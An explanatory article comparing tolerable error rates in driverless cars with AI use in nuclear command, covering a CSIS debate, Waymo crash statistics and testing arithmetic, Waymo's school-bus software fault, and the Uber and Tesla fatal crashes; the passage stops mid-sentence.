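# Why error rates acceptable in self-driving cars are not acceptable in nuclear command

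## The argument that nuclear command needs a stricter standard than driving

Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in American and Chinese cities, and occasionally one injures or kills somebody. Regulators have mostly tolerated this, partly because human drivers crash too. Few people would be as tolerant of errors in nuclear command, which consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit the order. Militaries call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications.

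On 24 January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, hosted a debate that compared the two fields. The motion was that the United States should rely more on artificial intelligence "to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems" (CSIS, *PONI Live Debate*, 2025). Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer, spoke for it. Paul Scharre, who directs studies at the Center for a New American Security, spoke against it. He is a former Army Ranger and led the Defense Department working group on autonomy in weapons.

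Mineiro defended using AI across nearly the whole of NC3, which she counted as more than 200 Pentagon programmes, from radios to satellites. She said engineers already use AI to design the chips, and missile-warning systems already use it to process signals. Her one exception was the automatic release of nuclear weapons without human oversight. Scharre accepted AI in chip design and autopilots on aircraft, but objected to AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons and in the information used to make it. Both were advocating a position, and their arguments were a little one-sided as a result. Mineiro admitted to some exaggeration for the occasion, and a year earlier Depp and Scharre (2024) had written in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, if militaries implemented it properly.

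Almost everybody agrees that a human must decide on launch. Herbert Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that he knows of no serious proposal to give that decision to a computer. But he also imagines a chain of command in which software does everything from reading satellite data to drafting a confident recommendation, which a president then approves. The president is a human "in the loop" but knows only what the software has supplied, so the error rate of the earlier stages still matters a great deal.

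The Pentagon has not settled the question. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that it was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. By November, though, Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, could cite a plan by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for software that would combine satellite, radar and other data to spot threats.

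### Scharre's premises

Scharre made his case in pieces, over an opening statement, a rebuttal and several answers to questions. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Human drivers set a low bar. Scharre put American road deaths at 30,000 a year and said that, on some of the data, self-driving cars may already do better than people.
2. Developers can test a car where it will operate. The streets of the trial are the streets of the service, and nuclear command has nothing like that.
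3. Accidents on the way to safe cars were probably unavoidable. He put this tentatively, and added that he did not think nuclear command could tolerate accidents of that kind.
4. Nuclear war offers no training data, since (thankfully, as both speakers said) nobody has fought one of the kind these systems exist to detect.
5. AI systems fail on situations outside their training data, and a nuclear crisis would be such a situation. A person can bring context to it, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he disbelieved a warning of five incoming missiles.
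6. People over-trust automation that usually works. Human crews were nominally in control of the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

Premises 1 to 3 explain why mistakes can be tolerated on the road, and premises 4 to 6 explain why to expect them in a nuclear crisis. The whole argument depends on Scharre's opening point that nuclear weapons can kill millions. Without it, the last three premises would show only that AI is bad at nuclear command.

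Scharre used "self-driving" both for cars that may already outperform people and for cars that ran into concrete barriers and fire trucks because their drivers trusted them too much. The cars that crashed this way had driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human must watch and take over. A driverless car has no such human, so the safety records of driverless cars and driver assistance are evidence about different things and should be separated before anyone tests the list.

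Scharre concluded from his premises that AI is "nowhere near reliable enough for applications that require zero tolerance for failures", and that nuclear command is such an application. Those words are in the transcript. A second remark, often repeated alongside them, is less well sourced. *ChatNC3*, Breaking Defense's report of the debate, paraphrases Scharre as saying that such an error rate may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a car crash, or even a conventional airstrike on the wrong target. No such sentence appears in the transcript, where Scharre says at that point that AI is great for lots of applications, including military ones. He later advised designers of conventional drones to limit the damage from a mistaken strike, for instance by looking at the size of the explosive and the range. The ranking from car crash to airstrike to nuclear response is therefore the reporter's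 interpretation, which may well be fair but which Scharre did not defend that day.

### Mineiro's reply

Mineiro argued mainly that AI could give the president more time to decide how to respond to an attack. An intercontinental missile leaves roughly 25 to 30 minutes for a response, and part of that is spent working out what the sensors have detected. If software can classify the objects and compute their flight paths faster, the president can spend more of those minutes on the decision.

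Scharre liked the aim but doubted the result. An algorithm's prediction might give a leader an extra minute, but it also adds uncertainty if the leader doesn't know whether to believe it. The worry here is too little trust rather than too much, and it has a precedent. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Faster analysis therefore helps only if people trust it about as much as they should.

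Mineiro said that nuclear command was the one area where she would never choose to accept risk, but also that "there's always risk as you approach zero". Presumably she aims for zero risk without expecting to reach it. But if some risk always remains, the useful comparison is between nuclear command with a given piece of AI and nuclear command without it, and nuclear command without AI has an alarming history too. Scharre had reminded the audience that in 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without noticing. The debate's discussant, Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, said a simple automated check might have caught the mistake. Scharre agreed that simple checks could help, but he objected to systems so complex that their operators do not understand them.

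### What the terms mean

An *error rate* is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which failures could have happened, measured in units such as miles, flight hours, alerts or years. Without the exposure, the number of failures means very little. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The error rate per mammogram was therefore zero for the first 10, 30% for the next 40 and 24% overall.

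A *human benchmark* is the error rate of people doing the same task as a machine under comparable conditions, such as that of radiologists reading the same X-rays without help. Scharre's figure of 30,000 road deaths a year must be divided by miles driven before it can serve as a benchmark, and those miles should resemble the ones that driverless cars cover, because city streets and motorways produce different crashes.

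Warning systems can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a report of a threat or target that is not there, like Petrov's five missiles. A *missed detection* is a failure to report one that is. In 2016 Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky, and the driver died. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A sensor set to react to fainter signals, for example, will miss less but raise more false alarms. A single accuracy figure does not show which error a system is prone to, and in nuclear command the two lead to very different disasters.

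*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish failing to act because the machine gave no alert from acting on a machine's wrong advice. The mammogram readers made the second kind of error. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share for very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was a sham, so these figures measure deference to supposed machine advice and are weak evidence of how any product would perform in a real clinic.

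Soldiers may be less prone to automation bias than the public. In the 2026 study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 236 cadets at the West Point military academy tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This counts somewhat against Scharre's sixth premise, though a survey that took a median of 12 minutes is very different from a missile warning. In Scharre's favor, the paper also cites a finding that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies, so a better peacetime record could make people worse at checking the machine.

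A *common-cause failure* is one fault that defeats several vehicles, sensors or safeguards together. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the roads of Wuhan, which police attributed to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. A single fault in a system that all the cars depend on could stop 100 of them at once, which unrelated faults would be very unlikely to do.

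The United States looks for confirmation of a nuclear attack from two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars. Suppose each gives a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million checks (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But suppose they also share a fault, perhaps in software that handles both feeds, that makes both give a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. They would then be wrong together about a hundred times as often, although each sensor's own false alarm rate would rise only slightly.

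The *always/never requirement* predates these AI systems. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. These two demands can conflict. For example, a lock inside the warhead opens only to a unique pattern of pulses and jams in a safe state on any other. This serves the "never" requirement very well, but it adds another part that must work when an order is genuine. The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that the American commands "have been asked to do the impossible", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

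### Three questions inside "acceptable"

Judging whether an error rate is acceptable involves asking how often the system fails, how often it can be allowed to fail, and how certain each figure is. Scharre's case touches on all three questions, which are easy to confuse.

How often a system fails has to be measured. Scharre guessed that AI might give the right answer 80 or 90% of the time, without naming a system or a task. Even if that guess is accurate, the number of errors depends on how many alerts the system handles. A system that is right about 90% of alerts will be wrong about once a year if it handles ten alerts a year, and about a hundred times if it handles a thousand.

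A *risk threshold* is a chosen limit on how often a system may fail, written as a maximum probability per unit of exposure. American warhead designers have several. In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before the arming signals arrive must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime, and in an accident such as a plane crash the limit is one in a million per accident. Both limits are above zero, but they cover only accidental detonation, not a false warning or bad advice to a president. On nuclear operations more broadly, the retired general Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, writes that the standard for accuracy and reliability "is absolute" (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Engineers cannot test a system against that standard, because no amount of testing can show a failure rate of exactly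 zero.

A clean record may be weak evidence that a system is reliable. A warning system that has judged 20 real alerts without a mistake could still have an error rate that everyone would find appalling, since a system that errs on one alert in ten would judge 20 correctly about 12% of the time (0.9^20). More trials would help, and self-driving cars can get them over millions of miles of driving. For nuclear command, Shanahan doubts that practice can make up for the lack of real trials, because no current model or simulation captures the whole enterprise in a real crisis.

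This last difficulty largely explains where Scharre draws the line between good and bad uses. He would let software identify a mobile missile launcher in an image, because that task has a right answer and someone can count the mistakes. He would not use it to predict a surprise attack, because nobody has a set of surprise nuclear attacks to test the predictions against.

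## Waymo's driverless taxis and what their record can prove

Waymo has come closest to supplying trials on that scale. The company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat and publishes how many miles they drive. Other American operators don't publish their mileage, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's news release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so nobody outside those companies can calculate how often their cars crash.

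As of late November 2026, the latest figures on Waymo's safety pages covered 271.3 million driverless miles through June. The miles come from Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). Over that distance, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than Waymo's human benchmark. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82% fewer that set off an airbag.

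These percentages are based on very different numbers of crashes. Waymo's published figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or worse, while Waymo had three. For crashes with any injury, the numbers are roughly 1,020 for human drivers and 180 for Waymo. Although three is a small number, luck can't explain the gap. If the benchmark is right, Waymo would have about 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers even at the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval.

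Waymo's earlier results were similar. The company reported reductions of 94% and 82% after 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026), and of 92% and 82% after 171 million miles, at the end of 2025. So reasonable doubts are mostly about the benchmark.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It weights the rate by the districts where its own cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human count of injury crashes, because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of such crashes are not reported to police.

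Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56. Waymo's rate is 0.67, so its reduction relative to human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes because it lacks a good estimate of how many go unreported. If the police miss some of these too, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than reported.

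The benchmark counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A Waymo that hits someone else's car is like one of those drivers, so the fair human rate to compare it with is one per 100 miles. Using one per 200 would make Waymo look twice as dangerous as it is.

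Several other things could bias the result:

- Waymo's cars often drive empty, and an empty car has nobody in it to injure. This lowers the injury rate without any better driving. But it can't do much to the airbag figures, because the airbags fire whether or not anybody is inside, and those figures show a similar reduction.
- Waymo's cars are fairly new. A study of insurance claims by Swiss Re and Waymo, over 25 million miles, compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and still found 90% fewer claims for bodily injury. The figure against all cars was 92%, so newness seems to explain little.
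- Official mileage data cannot be split by time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo does more of its driving then, the benchmark is unfair to Waymo.
- Waymo counts a crash as serious only after reading the police report, and marks the crash "unknown" if the report has not arrived. With just three serious crashes on the books, a few late reports would matter. Three more would cut the reduction from 95% to about 90%.

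None of these looks large enough to remove the gap. It is harder to say whether the average human driver is the right comparison, because that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark if a robotaxi replaces a typical driver, but too easy for judging whether software drives as well as an attentive, sober person. Waymo compares its software with such a person when it tests how well its cars avoid collisions, but it can't produce a crash rate for one because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive and sober.

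### The insurance institute's count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurance institute, accounted for unreported crashes by removing trivial ones from the driverless cars' record rather than adding estimated ones to the human drivers' record. Until June 2025, American rules required operators of driverless cars to report almost any contact, including a parking-gate arm coming down on the car, while human drivers often don't report far more serious crashes. The researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

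The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports about several companies' cars from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and any report that did not describe a crash on a public road with the automation engaged, which left 736. They judged that a person would or might have reported 159 of those. Of the 159, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had driven about 50 million miles.

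By this method, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). The method is subjective, but police involvement provides a partial check on it. Police appear in the federal data for 68% of the crashes that the researchers rated clearly reportable and 16% of those they rated not reportable.

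In the table, each cell gives Waymo's crashes per million miles and then the human rate.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues: injury crashes, 2021–2024 | Teoh and colleagues: all police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 v 1.95 | 0.25 v 1.33 | 1.10 v 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 v 6.71 | 0.31 v 1.27 | 1.56 v 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 v 2.49 | 0.39 v 1.73 | 1.16 v 4.01 |
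| Austin | 0.52 v 3.25 | 0 v 1.42 | 3.60 v 3.48 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 v 6.44 | no data | no data |
| All areas | 0.67 v 3.77 | 0.28 v 1.49 | 1.28 v 4.06 |

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, or from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so the Austin figure is almost no evidence of whether Waymo is safer than people. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and, by its own analysis, had 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

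In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. Much of the difference must come from geography. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city itself. Waymo gave extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice seems closer to the right comparison, but the human error rate can evidently change fivefold depending on where an analyst draws the boundary. Even the comparison least favorable to Waymo, between its broad count of its own injury crashes (0.67 per million miles) and the institute's human rate (1.27), puts Waymo 47% below human drivers.

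Across all areas, the two methods give almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, although their absolute rates differ by more than a factor of two. This agreement is reassuring, but the methods aren't fully independent. Both use mileage data from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd wrote guidelines for such comparisons with Waymo researchers. The institute also cautions that the results may not hold for other companies or for places where Waymo hasn't driven.

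### The fatal crashes

There have been at least three fatal crashes involving a Waymo with no human driver:

- In San Francisco on 19 January 2025, a speeding vehicle ran into a line of cars at a traffic light, killing a passenger in one of them and a dog. An empty Waymo was among the six vehicles it hit. The NBC Bay Area reporter Bigad Shaban found from federal records that this was the first fatal American collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.
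- In Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another vehicle struck the motorcyclist and drove off, according to a Waymo spokesperson quoted in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Waymo's report to the regulator, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph.
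- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a man who had stepped into the road and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had already slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph, and he struck its left rear side. Police said nobody was at fault, as Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports.

Nobody appears to have blamed the Waymo in any of these crashes, though the account of the Tempe collision comes from Waymo itself. Other companies' automated cars have killed people too. An Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018, but it had a human supervisor on board.

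Waymo's less serious crashes mostly look similar. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo to be the main contributor in 5 of its 64 driverless crashes, and possibly in another 5. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended each other. That difference may be due to chance, but it gives no support to the suspicion that cautious driverless cars get rear-ended more.

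Waymo's safety pages rightly include crashes that were not Waymo's fault, because the human benchmark also counts every vehicle in a crash, including the blameless ones. Excluding blameless crashes only for Waymo would unfairly make it look much safer. Involvement is also easier to count than fault, which is partly a legal question and often takes months to settle.

### Why proving a low death rate takes so many miles

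If a fleet has a death rate of *r* per mile, and every mile is an independent trial with the same small risk, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)^*n*, or very nearly e^(−*rn*). To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the fleet must drive enough miles without a death that this chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3.0. So after *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/*n*.

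Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 test cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By June 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, fast enough to cover it in about 16 months.

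The number of miles required depends on the human death rate. NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was 39,345 deaths, or 1.20 per 100 million miles (Scharre's figure of 30,000 deaths was rather low). Its estimate for the first half of 2025 was 1.06 per 100 million miles. Those rates would require 250 million and 283 million miles, respectively. These are national averages that include rural roads and freeways, so they are a poor benchmark for a city taxi service.

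Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet that is 20% safer would have to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate the improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and the safer fleet about 96. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 10 in either direction, so the gap of 24 is roughly two and a half times the random variation. That is about enough for a test at 95% confidence to detect the improvement four times out of five. After 275 million miles, the expected numbers of deaths are 3.0 and 2.4, which are too close to distinguish statistically. At its June pace, Waymo would need more than fifty years to drive 11 billion miles.

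Bigger improvements take far fewer miles to detect, because the gap between the two counts grows faster. Serious injuries are also far more common than deaths. This is why 271 million miles are plenty to support Waymo's claims about injuries but not claims about deaths.

### What 271 million miles show about deaths

Waymo's 271 million miles are just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths, and the San Francisco and Tempe crashes both fall within Waymo's total. (The Dallas crash doesn't, because it happened after June and outside the five areas.) With two fatal crashes instead of none, the upper bound on the fatality rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 6.3/*n*. That is 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

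The human figure of 1.09 includes every death, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison must also include the two Waymo crashes, even though the Waymos seem blameless. Leaving them out would lower the bound to 1.1, almost the same as the human figure.

The 1.09 figure is also in the wrong unit, because it counts deaths per mile driven by everybody, while Waymo's two cases are vehicles involved in fatal crashes. A fatal collision between two cars counts as two vehicles. The insurance institute's data allow a better comparison. Human drivers in its four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, and Waymo was in two. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be in two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 6% of the time.

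So the evidence leans in Waymo's favor but narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The comparison is also a little generous to Waymo, because about a fifth of the human crashes in the institute's data happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, where crashes are more likely to be fatal, and none of Waymo's did. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically meaningful result on deaths, and it reports them only within the category of serious injury or worse.

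The record on serious crashes offers some indirect evidence about deaths, since a car that avoids 95% of serious crashes probably avoids a good share of fatal ones. But Waymo's city figures imply that one of its three serious crashes happened in the Phoenix area and two in San Francisco, so two of the three are presumably the fatal crashes in Tempe and San Francisco. These numbers are too small to assume that deaths fall as much as injuries do.

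Waymo has also tested its software in simulations. It reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo was testing its own software on its own reconstructions of the crashes.

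### The school buses: one fault in every car

The 3/*n* rule treats all 271 million miles as trials of the same driver, but each Waymo software release changes how every car behaves. Waymo pools the releases in its statistics because splitting them up would leave too few miles in each, and traffic researchers often do the same with other safety technology. However, a good record under old software is weaker evidence of how safe a new release is.

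This happened in the autumn of 2025. By July of that year Waymo's system had driven 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*. A software release dated 20 August then introduced a new fault, which Waymo described in a report it submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and the release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on.

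All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the fault. In Atlanta, one Waymo stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and along its side while students were getting off. This was a common-cause failure, like the one that stopped Baidu's taxis in Wuhan, but it was less obvious because the cars otherwise kept working normally. Each was liable to make the same mistake when it met a bus in similar conditions.

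The faulty release was in wide use from mid-September to mid-November, when the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, for a total of some 16 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo could only have concluded that this release's death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, which is some 17 times the human rate. Waymo therefore can't rely on road statistics to clear new software before releasing it. It relies on simulation, engineering tests and a written safety case, which evidently missed the school-bus fault.

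Shared software does make it easier to correct a fault across a whole fleet. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and corrected all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The same number of human drivers could not be retrained in twelve days. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault. It announced a voluntary recall in December, but said that the software changes were sufficient and that it would not meet Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

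Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall. One on 12 January had a different cause, an error by a remote human assistant. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo stopped for the bus and sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

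On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The number of violations per mile could still have fallen a good deal, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the time since is much longer and the fleet now drives roughly twice as far each week. But the fix was supposed to stop the violations, and some continued after it.

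Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March. Incidents should be measured against the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encounter, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo appears to have published that number. Without it, nobody can compare the cars with Austin's other drivers, five of whom passed the same bus on 12 January.

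## Fatal and serious crashes at Uber, Cruise and Tesla

Other companies' automated cars have had crashes that are much harder to excuse than Waymo's. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. California took Cruise's driverless taxis off its roads in 2023 after one dragged a woman along a street. Teslas using driver assistance have run into parked fire engines and crossing trucks. In the Uber and Tesla crashes, a human was supposed to be watching the road, so those crashes are also evidence about how well people supervise a machine that usually works.

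### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber had fitted the SUV with experimental driving software and paid an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. The table follows the software's log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

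| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
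| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds off emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, with plenty of room to stop. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it then treated her as either stationary or travelling along the next lane, as a car or bicycle normally would. It never detected that she was walking across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

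Uber had also designed its software to delay emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, without alerting the operator to the delay. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely, not merely make it less severe.

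The car was roughly 70 feet from Herzberg when the one-second wait began. Police estimates of the braking available on that road imply a stopping distance of just under 70 feet. Full braking at that point might barely have saved her. Even allowing for the time brakes take to engage, it would have roughly halved the speed of the impact.

The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and was testing its own product, so the real system might have done worse.

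This left the operator as the main safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact. It named her distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber, which could have checked recordings of its operators but rarely did. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier.

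Her experience probably encouraged her to relax. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. But by the 3/*n* rule, driving that far without a death can't rule out a death rate nearly 500 times that of human drivers.

### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla drivers must supervise the car as Uber's operator did, but they are neither trained nor paid to do it. Tesla has sold two main driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Fortune (2022) reported that NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after a series of Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles or trucks with warning signs. In a similar crash in February 2023, a Model S on Autopilot was travelling at about 70 mph when it hit a fire engine standing across a Californian freeway lane, killing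 the Tesla's driver. Tesla settled the resulting lawsuit in September 2026, avoiding a jury trial, according to the Chinese report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026).

The investigators reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. It would be wrong to call these 956 Autopilot crashes. The breakdown in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets 377 of them aside, because another vehicle was at fault (165), the evidence was inconclusive (131), or Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully engaged (81). The rest were:

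- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, and 14 people died.
- 145 in which the car lost its grip, for instance on a wet road.
- 111 in which the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering without meaning to.
- 75 that involved a trial version of Full Self-Driving, one of them fatal.
- 37 of other kinds.

Most of the frontal crashes looked avoidable. In 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before the crash, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. A car at 70 mph travels more than 500 feet in that time. Where investigators could establish the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In July 2023 a Tesla in Virginia drove into the side of a truck turning across its path. A similar crash with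 a white trailer had killed an Autopilot user in 2016.

The 82% figure covers only drivers who crashed, leaving out those who looked up and braked in time, so it doesn't show that most Autopilot users were inattentive. But the drivers who crashed had passed Tesla's own attention checks, which is good evidence that the checks were too weak. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" and a design that discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving by switching off the automatic steering when they tried to adjust it by hand.

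In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall every car with Autopilot. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after finding a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

In August 2025 a Miami jury considered who should pay for a 2019 crash in Key Largo involving Tesla's Autopilot. The driver had dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing a 22-year-old woman and severely injuring her boyfriend, according to Carrier Management (2026). The driver's foot was on the accelerator. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for that kind of road, so the plaintiffs argued that the company should have made it impossible to switch Autopilot on there, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal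 “Autopilot” Crash* (2026).

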